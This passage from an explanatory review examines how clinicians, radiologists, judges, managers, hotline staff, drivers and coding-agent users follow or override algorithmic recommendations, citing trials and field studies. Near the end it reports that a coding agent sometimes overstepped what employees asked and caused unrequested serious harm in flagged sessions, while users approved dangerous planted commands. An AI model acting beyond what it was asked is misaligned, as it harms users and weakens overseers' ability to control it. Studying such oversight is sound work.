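In the 2025 study, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. OpenAI funded the research and took part in the analysis. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. Korom and colleagues report that the tool averted one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Combined with the percentages in the table, these figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%. Because errors were so common, most red alerts could be true, which is unlikely when a detector looks for something rare.

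The raters saw only the written record, so it is hard to tell better care from better notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the largest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. Part of that drop may reflect information that clinicians without the tool collected but didn't write down. However, the raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions, which longer notes don't easily explain. Two physicians reading the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error, but they didn't know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreements should not have favoured either group.

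Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured treatment failure, defined as coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who did not know which patients' clinicians had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment failure occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 whose clinician did not (2.0%).

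After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The 95% confidence interval was 0.55 to 1.08, so the true effect could be anything from a large benefit to a slight harm. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, so the two groups of patients came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. If treatment fails more often at clinics like that one, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it is.

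The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. A 13% reduction in failures, matching the fall in treatment errors in the earlier study, would have prevented about 12 failures among the roughly 4,700 patients in the AI group, too few to distinguish from chance. The two studies' results are therefore compatible. They suggest that most errors physicians find in records do not lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. This is unsurprising, because treatment errors appear in about half of visits and treatment fails in one in fifty.

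In the trial too, expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as high for each. But these clinicians were no better at giving antibiotics correctly to patients with a fever, or at diagnosing high blood pressure or malnutrition.

The groups may also have differed so little because some clinicians in the new control group had probably just spent weeks with the tool. The trial began on 22 April 2025, four days after the earlier study ended, and at almost all the same clinics. The earlier study suggests that people kept some of what they learned from the tool.

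### One thousand red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues asked a panel of Kenyan family physicians to review 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The panel rated 49% of them definitely safe and appropriate and another 42% mostly so. It rated only 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought their response was justified in 28.4%. The counts behind these percentages show where the disagreement lay:

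| Clinician's response | Alerts | Justified, according to the panel | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow | 232 | 18 | 214 |

Clinicians were rarely wrong to follow an alert fully. In 701 of the 1,000 cases, the panel objected to a response that followed the alert only in part or not at all. This is under-reliance, but its extent depends on how we count partial responses. If we treat the 918 alerts rated safe and appropriate as correct, clinicians rejected between 16% and 25% of them outright, or between 79% and 88% if partial responses count as rejections. Partial responses are hard to classify because one alert can contain several pieces of advice, and AI-written drafts raise the same problem.

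The panel may have been too severe on the clinicians. Advice can be safe and appropriate without being needed, and a suggestion to ask more about a patient's history could be rated that way even if the answer would have changed nothing. Clinicians may also have known things they did not write down, such as that the patient had refused a test or couldn't pay for it. Still, the panel backed only 18 of the 232 outright refusals, and undocumented reasons would have to be very common to explain most of the rest.

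The trial doesn't show why clinicians held back from acting on alerts. The effort account fits reasonably well, since changing a plan takes time and, according to Agweyu and colleagues, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Timing is another possible explanation, because a clinician who writes up the visit after the patient has left may agree with the alert but be unable to do much about it. These causes need different remedies, and a more accurate model wouldn't address either of them.

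The Penda evidence gives little reason to think that requiring clinicians to acknowledge an alert is enough to change their decisions. Clicking takes a second, while acting on the alert can mean reopening a conversation with the patient. In the first weeks, clinicians left almost as many problems unresolved with pop-ups that required a click as with no pop-ups, although the display faults make this an imperfect test. Neither study compared alerts that clinicians had to acknowledge with alerts they could ignore.

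Recording clinicians' acknowledgements of alerts helps an organisation find out afterwards what went wrong. During the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because it was not yet recording acknowledgements.

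### Routing by risk score

An alert prompts a person to reconsider their decision. An organisation can instead use AI to decide which cases a second person reviews. The largest completed trial of this is Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which randomised about 106,000 women in Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of radiologists.

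In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were 7.2% of the total. The software also flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans, and radiologists were told to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas, but only after reading the scan without them.

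*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the final results on interval cancers. These are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next screening round (or within two years). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers in each group.

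| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Scan readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group, with 44% fewer readings. At 50 scans an hour, the fewer readings save about 970 hours of a radiologist's time. The trial mainly tested whether reading most scans only once would miss more cancers. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out the 20% increase the researchers had set as their limit, but it doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

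Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening than those in the control group, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the other 65 probably have undiagnosed counterparts in the control group. Some of those will be found at the next screening, so the AI led to earlier treatment for cancers like these. Others might never have caused any trouble, and finding them only exposes women to treatment they didn't need. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. But there were 100 low-grade invasive cancers in the AI group and 67 in the control group, and only results from later screening rounds can show how much the extra detection is worth.

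### Why a routed case differs from an alert

At Penda, an alert had no effect unless the clinician chose to act on it. In MASAI, a scan with a score of 10 also goes to a second radiologist. The first radiologist can't decline the second reading, even if they are busy, confident or tired of false alarms, so under-reliance on the software can't affect who reads the scan.

With case routing, radiologists still decided whom to call back. Among the first 80,000 women, the software put 490 scans in the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were instructed to call back nearly all of these women unless the finding was clearly a false alarm. They called back only 189 (39%), of whom 136 had cancer. The radiologists were probably mostly right not to call back the rest, though their behaviour resembles that of Penda's clinicians. Calling back the other 301 women would have found few cancers unless the radiologists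 had missed a great many, and would have given most of those women a false alarm.

The second reader was not fully independent either. As is normal in that part of Sweden, they could see the first reader's assessment.

Every reader could see the score, so it also worked as advice, as intended. In the trial's 2023 safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues write that they hoped to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". Knowing that a scan is high-risk should make a radiologist look harder and miss less, while knowing that it is low-risk should reduce false alarms. This is a sensible use of information, but it means that the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the routing, the score or the marks on suspicious areas. According to Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers,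 reduces workload*, the researchers are now running the software on the control group's scans to find out how the score affected readers.

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI replaced one of the two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that detection was 4% higher than with two radiologists. In ScreenTrustMRI, a high AI risk score could reopen a woman's case after a clear mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that among these women, those who had an additional MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" less than a fifth as high as those who did not.

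### Cancers that get a low score

Routing leaves the human check weakest on the cancers that the software misses. If the software gives a low score to a scan with a cancer, only one radiologist reads it, instead of two as under the old system. That radiologist sees the scan labelled low-risk and, for scores of 1 to 7, has no marks to help. If knowing the risk makes radiologists slower to suspect cancer in low-risk scans, as the designers intended, it will also do so when the label is wrong.

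The figures from the first 80,000 women show how rarely the remaining reader finds anything:

| AI score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

In the lowest group, radiologists find about one cancer for every 5,000 scans they read. Bainbridge and the vigilance researchers would expect attention to fade under those conditions, and Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on the AI too much over time. If a programme stopped having people read these scans, the figures above suggest it would cut readings by about 81% compared with the old system, instead of 44%, and miss 6 of the 244 cancers that radiologists found. Some programmes may find that attractive, although the 6 don't include any cancers that radiologists might have found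 with more attention.

We don't know how many cancers the low-scored group contained. The best indication comes from *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a retrospective study that included the software version used in MASAI. That version gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the share for cancers found at screening to 93.5%, but the share for interval cancers did not change. A programme that checks such an upgrade only against the cancers it finds will therefore see a clear improvement, even though the cancers that get past screening are no more likely than before to get a second reader.

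Low scores do not explain all of those cancers. Some grow quickly after a scan that was truly clear, so a second radiologist would not have seen them either. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the previous mammogram. Software may also be more likely to miss certain types of cancer. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the control group. That difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues point to a retrospective study that did not find lower scores for this type.

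The results for the whole trial limit how much harm low scores could have caused. If they had led to many additional missed cancers, the AI group should have had more interval cancers, unless better detection among high-scored scans offset them. An average can't rule out that some women gained from the new system while others lost.

When screening misses a woman's cancer, she will usually be diagnosed eventually, and Sweden's cancer registry makes it possible to link that diagnosis to her earlier scan. The recruiter whose software rejects 60 applicants has no similar record for identifying mistaken rejections. Allegretto reports that the MASAI team is now reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the original scans. Many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening, according to Lund University. In November 2026 England began a trial that is due to include nearly 700,000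 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

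## Records of systems in daily use

Most organisations that introduce an AI tool give it to everyone in a job without running a trial, and keep records of what it recommended, what each worker decided and sometimes what happened next. These records can cover years of ordinary work. But nobody has planted errors in them or asked experts for the right answers, so a researcher has to work out afterwards which overrides were mistakes.

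### Outcomes that nobody sees

A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. Court records show whether a released defendant later misses a hearing or is arrested again, both of which count as misconduct. A detained defendant can do neither, so the records can't show whether the detention was necessary, or whether an algorithm that recommended release was right.

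Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. An algorithm would also release 80, including 70 of the people the judge released. Nine of those 70 commit misconduct, as do 3 of the 10 whom only the judge released, so the judge's misconduct rate is 12 out of 80, or 15%. The 10 whom only the algorithm would release are in jail, so we can't observe how they would have behaved. If all of them would have behaved well, the algorithm's rate is 9 out of 80, or 11%. If none of them would have, it is 19 out of 80, or 24%. The judge's rate could therefore be higher or lower than the algorithm's.

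Detained defendants might not have behaved like released defendants with similar risk scores, because the judge may have had private information about them, such as a threat to a witness. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States. Under the best and worst assumptions about how every detained defendant would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

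They narrowed this range by using the way the court assigned cases. Judges worked rotating shifts, so among people arrested at the same time and place, it was close to random which judge a defendant got. Strict and lenient judges therefore saw similar defendants. Angelova and colleagues plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the share of defendants the judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. A judge who released everyone would leave no outcomes hidden, so the end of the line estimates how many of all defendants would commit misconduct, which was 14.7%. Repeating this for defendants up to each risk score shows how the algorithm would have done at different release rates. Each judge then gets a score:

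cost of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The measure is zero for a judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does but prefers to release more of them, so it separates prediction errors from leniency. It depends on extending the line correctly, but many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants, so for those judges the line did not have to extend far.

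### Which overrides go wrong

The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain. At the same release rates, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. They also estimate that 69% would have done better by releasing the same number of defendants at random, but the uncertainty range for that figure is about 40% to nearly 100%.

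Going by the published averages, the detentions prevented little misconduct. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, or about 13.2 people for every 100 defendants. Releasing everyone would have raised that to about 14.7. The judges therefore detained 17 people per 100 to prevent misconduct by about 1.5 of them, which would make the detained group less risky (9%) than the released group (16%). The 14.7 figure could easily be off by a point or two, enough to make the detained group somewhat riskier, but even then most of the people in jail would not have committed misconduct.

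About 10% of judges beat the algorithm. To find out what they did differently, Angelova and colleagues compared a somewhat larger group of stronger judges with the rest. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar criminal records. Experience, gender and political party made no clear difference, though former police officers were less likely to be among the stronger judges. Judges' results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64), so the gap between the groups was not just luck.

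Stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact predicts risk well. They were more likely to release people whom court staff had flagged for aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, which do predict misconduct. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. After a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, weaker judges' release rates for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while stronger judges' rates barely changed. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones put more weight on mental health, drug problems and financial resources, and less on race.

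Stronger judges also set cash bail less often and ordered supervision and drug and alcohol conditions more often, which is another possible explanation for their results. If supervision or treatment prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate without being any better at choosing whom to release. The method treats every decision as either release or detention, so it would count that lower rate as skill in predicting risk.

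Employers have a similar problem with applicants they turn down. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017) studied 15 companies filling low-skilled service jobs. A computerised test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. After the companies introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays mattered to these companies because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks were paid training.

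For each person a manager hired, the researchers counted one exception for every unhired applicant with a better colour, then divided the total by the largest number possible. Suppose 5 applicants are green, 3 yellow and 2 red, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. The yellow hire counts as 4 exceptions because 4 greens went unhired. Hiring both reds would have produced the most exceptions, 8 for each red, or 16 in total. The exception rate is therefore 4 out of 16, or 25%. The average rate in the records was 22%.

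Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar pools of applicants. Those managers may have had unusually weak green applicants. But some applicants who were passed over were hired in a later month, so their stays can be compared with those of the people chosen ahead of them. When a manager had picked a red applicant first, the greens and yellows from the same pool who were hired later stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the red hire. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance.

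The records don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all said no would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues found the same pattern in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where it is less likely that every green applicant said no. Managers also didn't seem to be choosing people who would leave sooner but work faster. Among the quarter of hires with data on output per hour, those whose managers made many exceptions were no more productive.

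Monitoring the people who override most often could have helped with these hiring managers, but it would not have identified the weak bail judges, who overrode the algorithm as often as the strong ones.

### Overrides that serve another goal

Bail judges in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied may legally consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges can also consider how much an offender is to blame, which makes their overrides harder to evaluate. In the early 2000s, Virginia began using risk scores to divert low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies away from jail and prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares offenders just either side of the cut-off for a recommended diversion. Those whose scores just qualified were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.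 The scores therefore influenced judges, but judges followed fewer than half of the diversion recommendations. Reoffending did not clearly fall, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Much of the disagreement was about age. Young people reoffend more, so the algorithm gives them higher risk scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. It rose by 4. Not every departure from the score is under-reliance here, because a judge can accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think a shorter sentence is fair.

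Judges' overrides were not always principled, however. Racial disparities grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because judges there were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

Favouring defendants by age, race, education or seriousness of charge can't explain the results for bail judges. Some judges may similarly have had a different goal, such as leniency towards the young despite the law. But when Angelova and colleagues divided defendants by these characteristics, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm within every group.

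Judges may also want to avoid blame. Several Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more if they release someone who reoffends than if they lock up someone who would not have reoffended. A low risk score might protect them by serving as a second opinion. Albright's findings in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* fit this idea. After a change that gave bail judges recommendations in some cases but not others, a recommendation to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

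Fear of blame can also make judges follow an algorithm without making better decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed.

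Ride-hailing drivers' interests can conflict with the company's. In *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a large Asian platform that began advising drivers where to go next. The algorithm was designed to make the whole system efficient, which does not necessarily maximise any one driver's earnings, so a driver might do well to ignore advice that is right for the platform.

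Drivers were less likely to follow the advice when it conflicted with their experience of that place at that time. This experience could include private information, such as which station exit passengers use, or just a few unlucky evenings. A driver who has twice waited 40 minutes outside a stadium may avoid it, even though the platform has data from thousands of trips there.

Drivers were also less likely to follow advice when other drivers were doing something different from what it recommended. Drivers gathered in one spot may know about a concert that the algorithm hasn't accounted for, but they may equally be copying each other. Copying is especially harmful with location advice, because drivers are often needed where their colleagues are not. Rejecting the advice was a mistake only if the driver would have done better by following it, and nobody can observe what the driver would have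 earned at the recommended location.

### Scores that a fault made wrong

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a technical fault let researchers see how workers respond when scores used in real cases are wrong. Staff at the county's child welfare hotline decide which calls to send for investigation. From August 2016, an algorithm showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on government records about the family. If the risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the screen also labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff could still decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

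For some time, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the score's inputs. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated what each score should have been. Staff had sent 66% of all calls with the mandatory label for investigation, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label, so they had some ability to spot undeserved labels. If we treat those labels as wrong outputs, over-reliance was 57%.

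Staff were much better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls shown with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. They investigated calls that should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw. The investigations suggest that staff were right to worry. In the same band of scores, more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others. As with bail, nobody knows what investigators would have found in the calls they never looked into.

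De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff caught these errors partly because they could still open the underlying records, where the family's history was correct. Staff had also heard the call and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People hired later might not do as well. The tool showed only a score, not the inputs behind it. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led staff to trust the faulty inputs instead of opening the records.

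Some differences between the two scores came from later changes to the records rather than from the fault, such as when a different adult was identified as the perpetrator. If an investigation led to such a change, the recalculated score could make the original decision to investigate look wiser than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe these changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

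Comparing the bail judges with the hotline staff, who seem to have done far better, is unfair to the judges. The hotline study tested whether staff noticed when a tool was broken, while Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges could outperform a working one. Hotline staff might also have done worse than a working algorithm when they overrode it.

### Single commands and whole plans

The records of coding agents are much newer. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, each of which covers a single action, but Anthropic also reported in August 2026 that they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see or switched them off, so the 97% covers only the prompts that remain.

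Anthropic suggests that the approval rate is high because people click without reading, but it could also be high because nearly all the actions are safe. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and users reject 30 of the 1,000. Catching or missing the dangerous one changes the approval rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the rate is almost no evidence of how carefully people read. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%. A rise to 97% could mean that users became more careless or that the agent improved.

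Dangerous actions seem to be rare. For that earlier post, Anthropic collected only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what an employee asked for, and said the number was small because the agent has to attempt something dangerous before anyone can record it. But the collection included only actions that an employee had refused or that someone flagged later, so it would miss dangerous actions that people approved and nobody noticed.

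There is also evidence of careless approval. The paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their sessions. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those where an automated check made the decisions. The flagged sessions are not typical, and people may choose manual approval for riskier work, so the gap doesn't show that manual approval is worse. The 6.3% figure does show that people sometimes approve harmful actions outside experiments. Both explanations can be true, as the effort account would predict.

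The 39% rejection rate for plans shows that users are not indifferent to everything the agent proposes. It is tempting to conclude that people review more carefully when they see a larger piece of work. Yet a plan also has more parts that could be wrong. If a user would reject any single step 3% of the time, and rejects a plan whenever one step is unacceptable, then the chance of rejecting a plan with 16 independent steps is

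1 − 0.97^16 ≈ 39%

So the same level of care could produce both figures. A user may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because the plan seems dangerous.

Even so, asking users to approve a 16-step plan as a whole interrupts them once instead of 16 times, and changing course is easier before the work begins. But a plan to "clean up old files" may look fine while the command that carries it out deletes the wrong folder. Plan approval can replace many routine prompts, but something still has to check the few commands that could do serious damage. Researchers could test whether people read plans more carefully than single commands by planting the same mistake in both and comparing how often users catch it.

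Supervision also changes as users gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with around 10 sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also more often let the agent act without asking for approval each time. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

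The higher interruption rate does not necessarily mean closer supervision. An agent that no longer stops for approval can do more in each turn. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as new users' turns, interrupting 9% of them is equivalent to interrupting 4.5% of turns of the new users' length, slightly below the new users' rate. New users also have less need to interrupt, because they can refuse an action when the agent asks for approval. Interrupting prevents damage only if the user notices the problem in time, which is difficult when the system usually works, as Bainbridge described.

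### Feedback on overrides

People can learn to override well only if they find out how their decisions turned out. In all these jobs, they can find out about the option they chose but not the one they rejected:

| Worker | Outcome that may come to light | Outcome that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judge | Misconduct by someone released | What a detained person would have done |
| Hiring manager | How long a hire stays | How a rejected applicant would have done |
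| Hotline worker | What an investigation finds | What an investigation would have found in a call screened out |
| Driver | Earnings in the place they chose | Earnings in the place the algorithm recommended |
| User of a coding agent | What an approved command did | What a rejected command would have done |

Even the outcomes in the middle column may not reach the person who made the decision. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired. When a released defendant was arrested again, the new case usually went to a different judge.

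Drivers and coding-agent users get the fastest feedback, but it doesn't always help them. A driver who never follows the advice never learns whether it would have helped. Approving hundreds of harmless commands doesn't teach a user to recognise a dangerous one. The hotline staff caught many errors because they had good information before they decided. None of these studies varied workers' feedback, so they can't show how much overrides would improve if feedback were better.

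Hoffman and colleagues suggest giving managers more feedback on the quality of their hires. Angelova and colleagues propose regularly telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. This could mislead judges if they hear only about those defendants. For example, if 30% of the defendants who commit misconduct have no telephone number, a judge might treat a missing number as a warning sign, even if 30% of the defendants who behave well have no number either. Judges would need to hear about both groups to learn that a missing number doesn't predict misconduct.

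## Observation and interviews in workplaces

System records show what a worker decided, but usually not what happened between seeing a recommendation and deciding. To find out, some researchers do ethnography, which means spending months or years alongside people at work, taking notes on what they do and asking them about it. This suits the study of routing around, because most ways of doing it leave an ordinary-looking record. A recruiter who dislikes the screening tool has at least four options:

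| Type | What the recruiter does | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the tool | Opens the score, then decides as before | Score viewed |
| Complying on paper | Decides first, then cites the score as the reason | Decision based on the score |
| Feeding it chosen inputs | Rewords a good applicant's file until the score rises | A high score |
| Using an informal expert | Asks a colleague which scores to believe | Normal use |

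Each of these might protect a good applicant from a bad tool, but they also make it harder to discover that the tool is bad.

### Ignoring the tool

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied a teaching hospital in a major US city. Starting in January 2019, they spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists, and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used AI tools, for lung cancer, breast cancer and children's bone age. In each department, radiologists formed their own judgment and then looked at the AI's result. The result differed from their judgment in most of the observed cases, and never came with an explanation.

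Only the lung radiologists regularly changed their minds. When the AI marked a spot they had not marked, they zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring slices of the scan, adjusted the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist who got three unexpected marks rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. The radiologists said the extra time was worthwhile because the AI sometimes found things they had missed.

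The breast radiologists usually glanced at the AI tool's marks and dismissed them. They each saw over 100 patients a day, with less than three minutes per case, and complained that the tool marked harmless scars and calcifications. One said, "It's actually just another step for me to do." The bone-age radiologists compared a single x-ray of the hand with textbook images set one year apart, while the AI gave ages in years and months. One radiologist judged a boy to be between 8 and 9, saw that the AI put him closer to 10, went over the same images again, learned nothing new and kept the original judgment.

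Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists question an AI result when it can settle a real doubt, when they have time, and when they have other images to check it against. This fits the effort account, since a check has to be informative and not take too much effort. How often the AI's marks were right may also have mattered. One lung radiologist remarked that almost everyone has nodules, so an extra mark on a lung scan has a fair chance of pointing to a real one. Breast cancer is much rarer. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening with AI found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women. At that rate, a radiologist with 100 patients a day would see about two cancers every three days, and nearly all the extra marks would be false, though this hospital's patients may have been at higher risk. Dismissing most of the marks could therefore have been correct, as long as the radiologists didn't dismiss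 the few that mattered. Lebovitz and colleagues could not tell whether it was, because they had no long-term record of the patients' health.

Ignoring the bone-age tool may have done little harm. In published tests, its classification of children as normal or abnormal matched radiologists' in over 95% of cases. A child can be in the normal range whether the bone age is eight and a half or nearly ten, so many of the disagreements might not have changed the diagnosis.

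The comparison between departments is also weaker than it might seem with 40 radiologists. Their behaviour differed mainly by department, so this is closer to a comparison of three cases than of 40 people. The departments differed in disease, type of image, software and workload all at once.

All the radiologists clicked to display the AI's results, so a usage log would have made the tools look equally successful everywhere. The bone-age radiologists wanted to know which bones the AI's results were based on. Software that highlights the relevant parts of the x-ray existed for that algorithm, but the hospital had not installed it. By quietly dismissing the AI's results, radiologists protected patients from false marks but did not tell anyone that this feature was needed.

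*Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017), an ethnography comparing web journalism with criminal justice, reports surprising similarities in how people in the two fields used algorithms. In both, Christin found a gap between the intended and actual uses, according to Stanford News (2017). The gap is therefore unlikely to come only from doctors' professional pride or the difficulty of reading scans.

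Workers can also disagree with a tool openly. De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that Allegheny County introduced its child welfare score to help with calls that leave the risk unclear. A hotline worker who gives a detailed, alarming call more weight than a low score is using the tool as intended. *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare* (2022) cites an earlier finding that frontline workers asked supervisors to approve an override when they thought an algorithmic decision was wrong. By asking, workers let a supervisor know about the suspected error. But asking takes longer than silently ignoring a score, so workers may do it only when they feel strongly about a case.

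### Complying on paper

Pachidi and colleagues spent two years studying the sales department of a large telecoms company for *Make Way for the Algorithms* (2021). The company's 100 or so account managers sold to other businesses. They got to know their customers over lunches and at sporting events, and kept track of their family lives. Data scientists who were unfamiliar with sales then introduced a model that used historical data to predict what customers needed.

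The account managers said they were using the model to find sales opportunities, but mostly carried on as before. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), the data scientists hid how little the account managers used the model and told management it was a great success. Management fully introduced the model, and the account managers eventually lost their jobs. Pachidi says people often play along with a new system they disagree with because they have no time to question it or don't want to seem like bad colleagues.

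Pretending to comply may have protected customers for a while from a model that nobody had shown to be better. It also removed the evidence that could have shown whether it was. Suppose 20 of the 100 account managers used the model and 80 only said they did. If the company knew who had used it, it could at least compare the two groups' sales. If all 100 claim to use it, the company has no comparison group and could credit the model with gains that came from a good year for the whole market.

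Pachidi and colleagues conclude that the account managers' pretence backfired. It plausibly helped the data scientists make their case, but a company keen on analytics might have replaced the account managers even if they had objected openly. A study of one company can't show whether it would have. The model may also have been better than the account managers believed, since they had hardly tried it.

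People who supervise coding agents can formally meet a review requirement by approving work they haven't understood. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring and interruptions more demanding also agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand. Tiring supervision may lead to careless approval, or developers may find monitoring harder because they don't understand the code. In 59% of responses about giving agents more autonomy, developers mentioned limits on what the agent can do, a view of what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions. Being able to undo an action makes an uninformed approval less harmful, but only if someone notices the mistake.

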